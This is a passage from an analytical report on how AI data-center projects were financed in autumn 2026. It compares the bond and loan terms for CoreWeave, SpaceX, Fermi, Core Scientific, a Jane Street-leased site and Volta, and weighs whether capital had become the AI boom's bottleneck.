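Developers have also raised more than $8 billion from junk bonds to construct buildings that CoreWeave will rent, according to The Next Web. In late September an affiliate of Blue Owl and its partners paid 9.25% on a five-year bond for the Virginia site, where CoreWeave is the only tenant. That is about 2 percentage points more than the estimated cost of the November loan based on Meta's contract, though the bond finances a building and the loan finances chips.

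### Cash up front from SpaceX, and no tenant at Fermi

All three major rating agencies consider SpaceX investment grade, but the company that will lease it chips still asked for more protection as talks went on. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the October commitment letter mentioned only quarterly rent. The final lease in December also required SpaceX to pay 15% of the cost up front.

After two years of payments, SpaceX will still owe about $490 million for each $1 billion of chips. If it defaulted then, the leasing company could recover its money as long as the chips sold for about half their original price. But if Dayen is right that heavily used chips last no more than two years, the leasing company depends on SpaceX's ability to pay even under these terms.

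Fermi is developing a power and data-center campus called Project Matador, but it has only a non-binding letter of intent from a prospective tenant. Cape Fear Advisors puts the effective rates on Fermi's turbine and equipment loans at 12.3% to 16.9%. Gas turbines should be fairly easy to resell when new ones take years to arrive, so those rates suggest that lenders charge a lot when there is no signed lease, even if the collateral is good. The rates are weaker evidence of what lenders demanded in the autumn, because Fermi may have agreed to some of the loans earlier.

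Core Scientific's one-year loan shows lenders trying to get repaid quickly. Its interest rate starts at 3.5 percentage points above the benchmark and rises in three steps to 4.75 points above it. If Core Scientific sells shares or assets, borrows elsewhere or receives a termination fee from a tenant, it must first put that money toward repaying the loan.

### The Jane Street debt

A lease with a rich tenant from outside the AI industry didn't keep one project's bonds from going bad. Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm that spends heavily on AI computing, signed a lease at Zenith Arc, a data-center project in Oklahoma. In August, Cobo's *Jane Street Lease Backs $2.25 Billion Green Data Center Bond Issuance* (2026) reported that the project had sold $2.25 billion of bonds backed by that lease. By September, Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* was reporting that debt tied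 to the firm, very probably the same bonds, had gone bad.

"Sours" most likely means a fall in price, since nothing suggests a missed payment. Investors might have feared a construction delay, or found that newer AI bonds paid more. Higher interest rates would also have lowered the price of a fixed-rate bond. The fall is therefore weak evidence about Jane Street's lease, but it shows that buyers of new data-center debt could lose money on paper within weeks.

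### Four explanations for higher rates

Part of the increase was unrelated to data centers. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site about Wall Street's worries over AI debt, says investment-grade technology bonds yielded about 6% in October, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds rose from under 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7%. Even a developer with a perfect lease would have had to pay more interest, and couldn't have raised the rent to make up for it.

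Some borrowers' weakness explains much of the difference in rates between deals, such as Fermi's and SpaceX's. It explains less well why CoreWeave's spread rose by a full percentage point in three months, unless CoreWeave had become that much riskier.

The Virginia bond yielded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average bond with the same rating, BB-, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. This comparison is cleaner because it removes most of the effect of general interest rates and the borrower's overall credit. On $1.1 billion, the extra 2.7 points cost about $30 million a year. S&P cited the project's dependence on one junk-rated tenant as a key risk. The site also isn't finished, and investors may already have owned enough AI debt.

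The last of these reasons, heavy supply, could push up rates even if every project were sound. Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities told clients that finding buyers who want more exposure to the same few guarantors may become harder than finding a strong company to guarantee the debt. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management said banks were willing to offer investors better terms on the next deal, even if that lowered the price of the one they had just bought. If the next five-year bond pays a percentage point more, the current one loses roughly 4 cents on the dollar, so investors have a reason to wait, and if they all wait, the next bond has to pay more.

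Investors also objected to the layered contracts themselves, and this objection is the closest to Hoffman's argument. 金融界 reports that they were increasingly worried about clauses that let customers cancel, and that Oracle's notice added to the worry. One hedge fund turned down a deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A law firm partner had seen deals that let the customer leave after a 180-day delay.

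It is impossible to tell from these deals how much investors charged for that risk. Volta differs from CoreWeave in age, country, customer, equity and contract length, as well as price. Isolating the effect of the contracts would take two loans made in the same week to similar borrowers with the same tenant, one with a right to leave after a delay and one without, and none of these deals comes close to that. The evidence that lenders cared about the contracts therefore comes more from the deals they refused and the terms they asked for than from the interest rates.

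### Whether money had become the bottleneck

On the morning of 15 October, the day Volta's loan sold, Hoffman published the column saying that the AI boom's next bottleneck was money rather than chips. If that is right, some projects with customers and access to chips are likely to fail because nobody will fund them on workable terms.

In October, more than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers interviewed for the 金融界 report agreed that raising money had become clearly harder than a few months earlier. Carlyle had turned down several recent deals, and KKR was avoiding remote data centers that would be hard to reuse. At least 18 data-center financings in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets had double-digit yields. One large European bank said it could take five months to sell its loans or transfer their risk, during which it had less room to make new ones. Firmus, an AI data-center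 operator, withdrew a planned $5 billion share listing in Australia and said it would look for private money instead.

Other evidence suggests that money was still available. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, described the autumn as "a change in temperature, not a change of season". The day after Hoffman's column, Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, argued in Semafor that money would not be what derailed AI. On 20 October Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed*, wrote that the AI giants kept borrowing as interest rates rose. Hoffman's two columns are compatible if money is scarce mainly for smaller companies. But smaller companies could still raise money too, as Nscale did with $3.36 billion in convertible notes.

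Epoch AI had concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for the leading AI labs. Much of its evidence came from early 2026, when borrowing was cheaper. In April, for example, a joint venture involving Fluidstack sold $5.7 billion of bonds at 6.25%, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo’s US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for the giants and for labs that can rely on a giant's credit, but it is less convincing for a company like Volta.

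Volta did get its $5 billion, though borrowing it was expensive. A high enough interest rate can stop a project even when lenders are willing to fund it. At 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds that week, repaying the loan over six years would take about $1.32 billion a year. After those payments and rent, Volta would have about $50 million a year left for electricity, staff and profit, so it would probably have had no reason to build.
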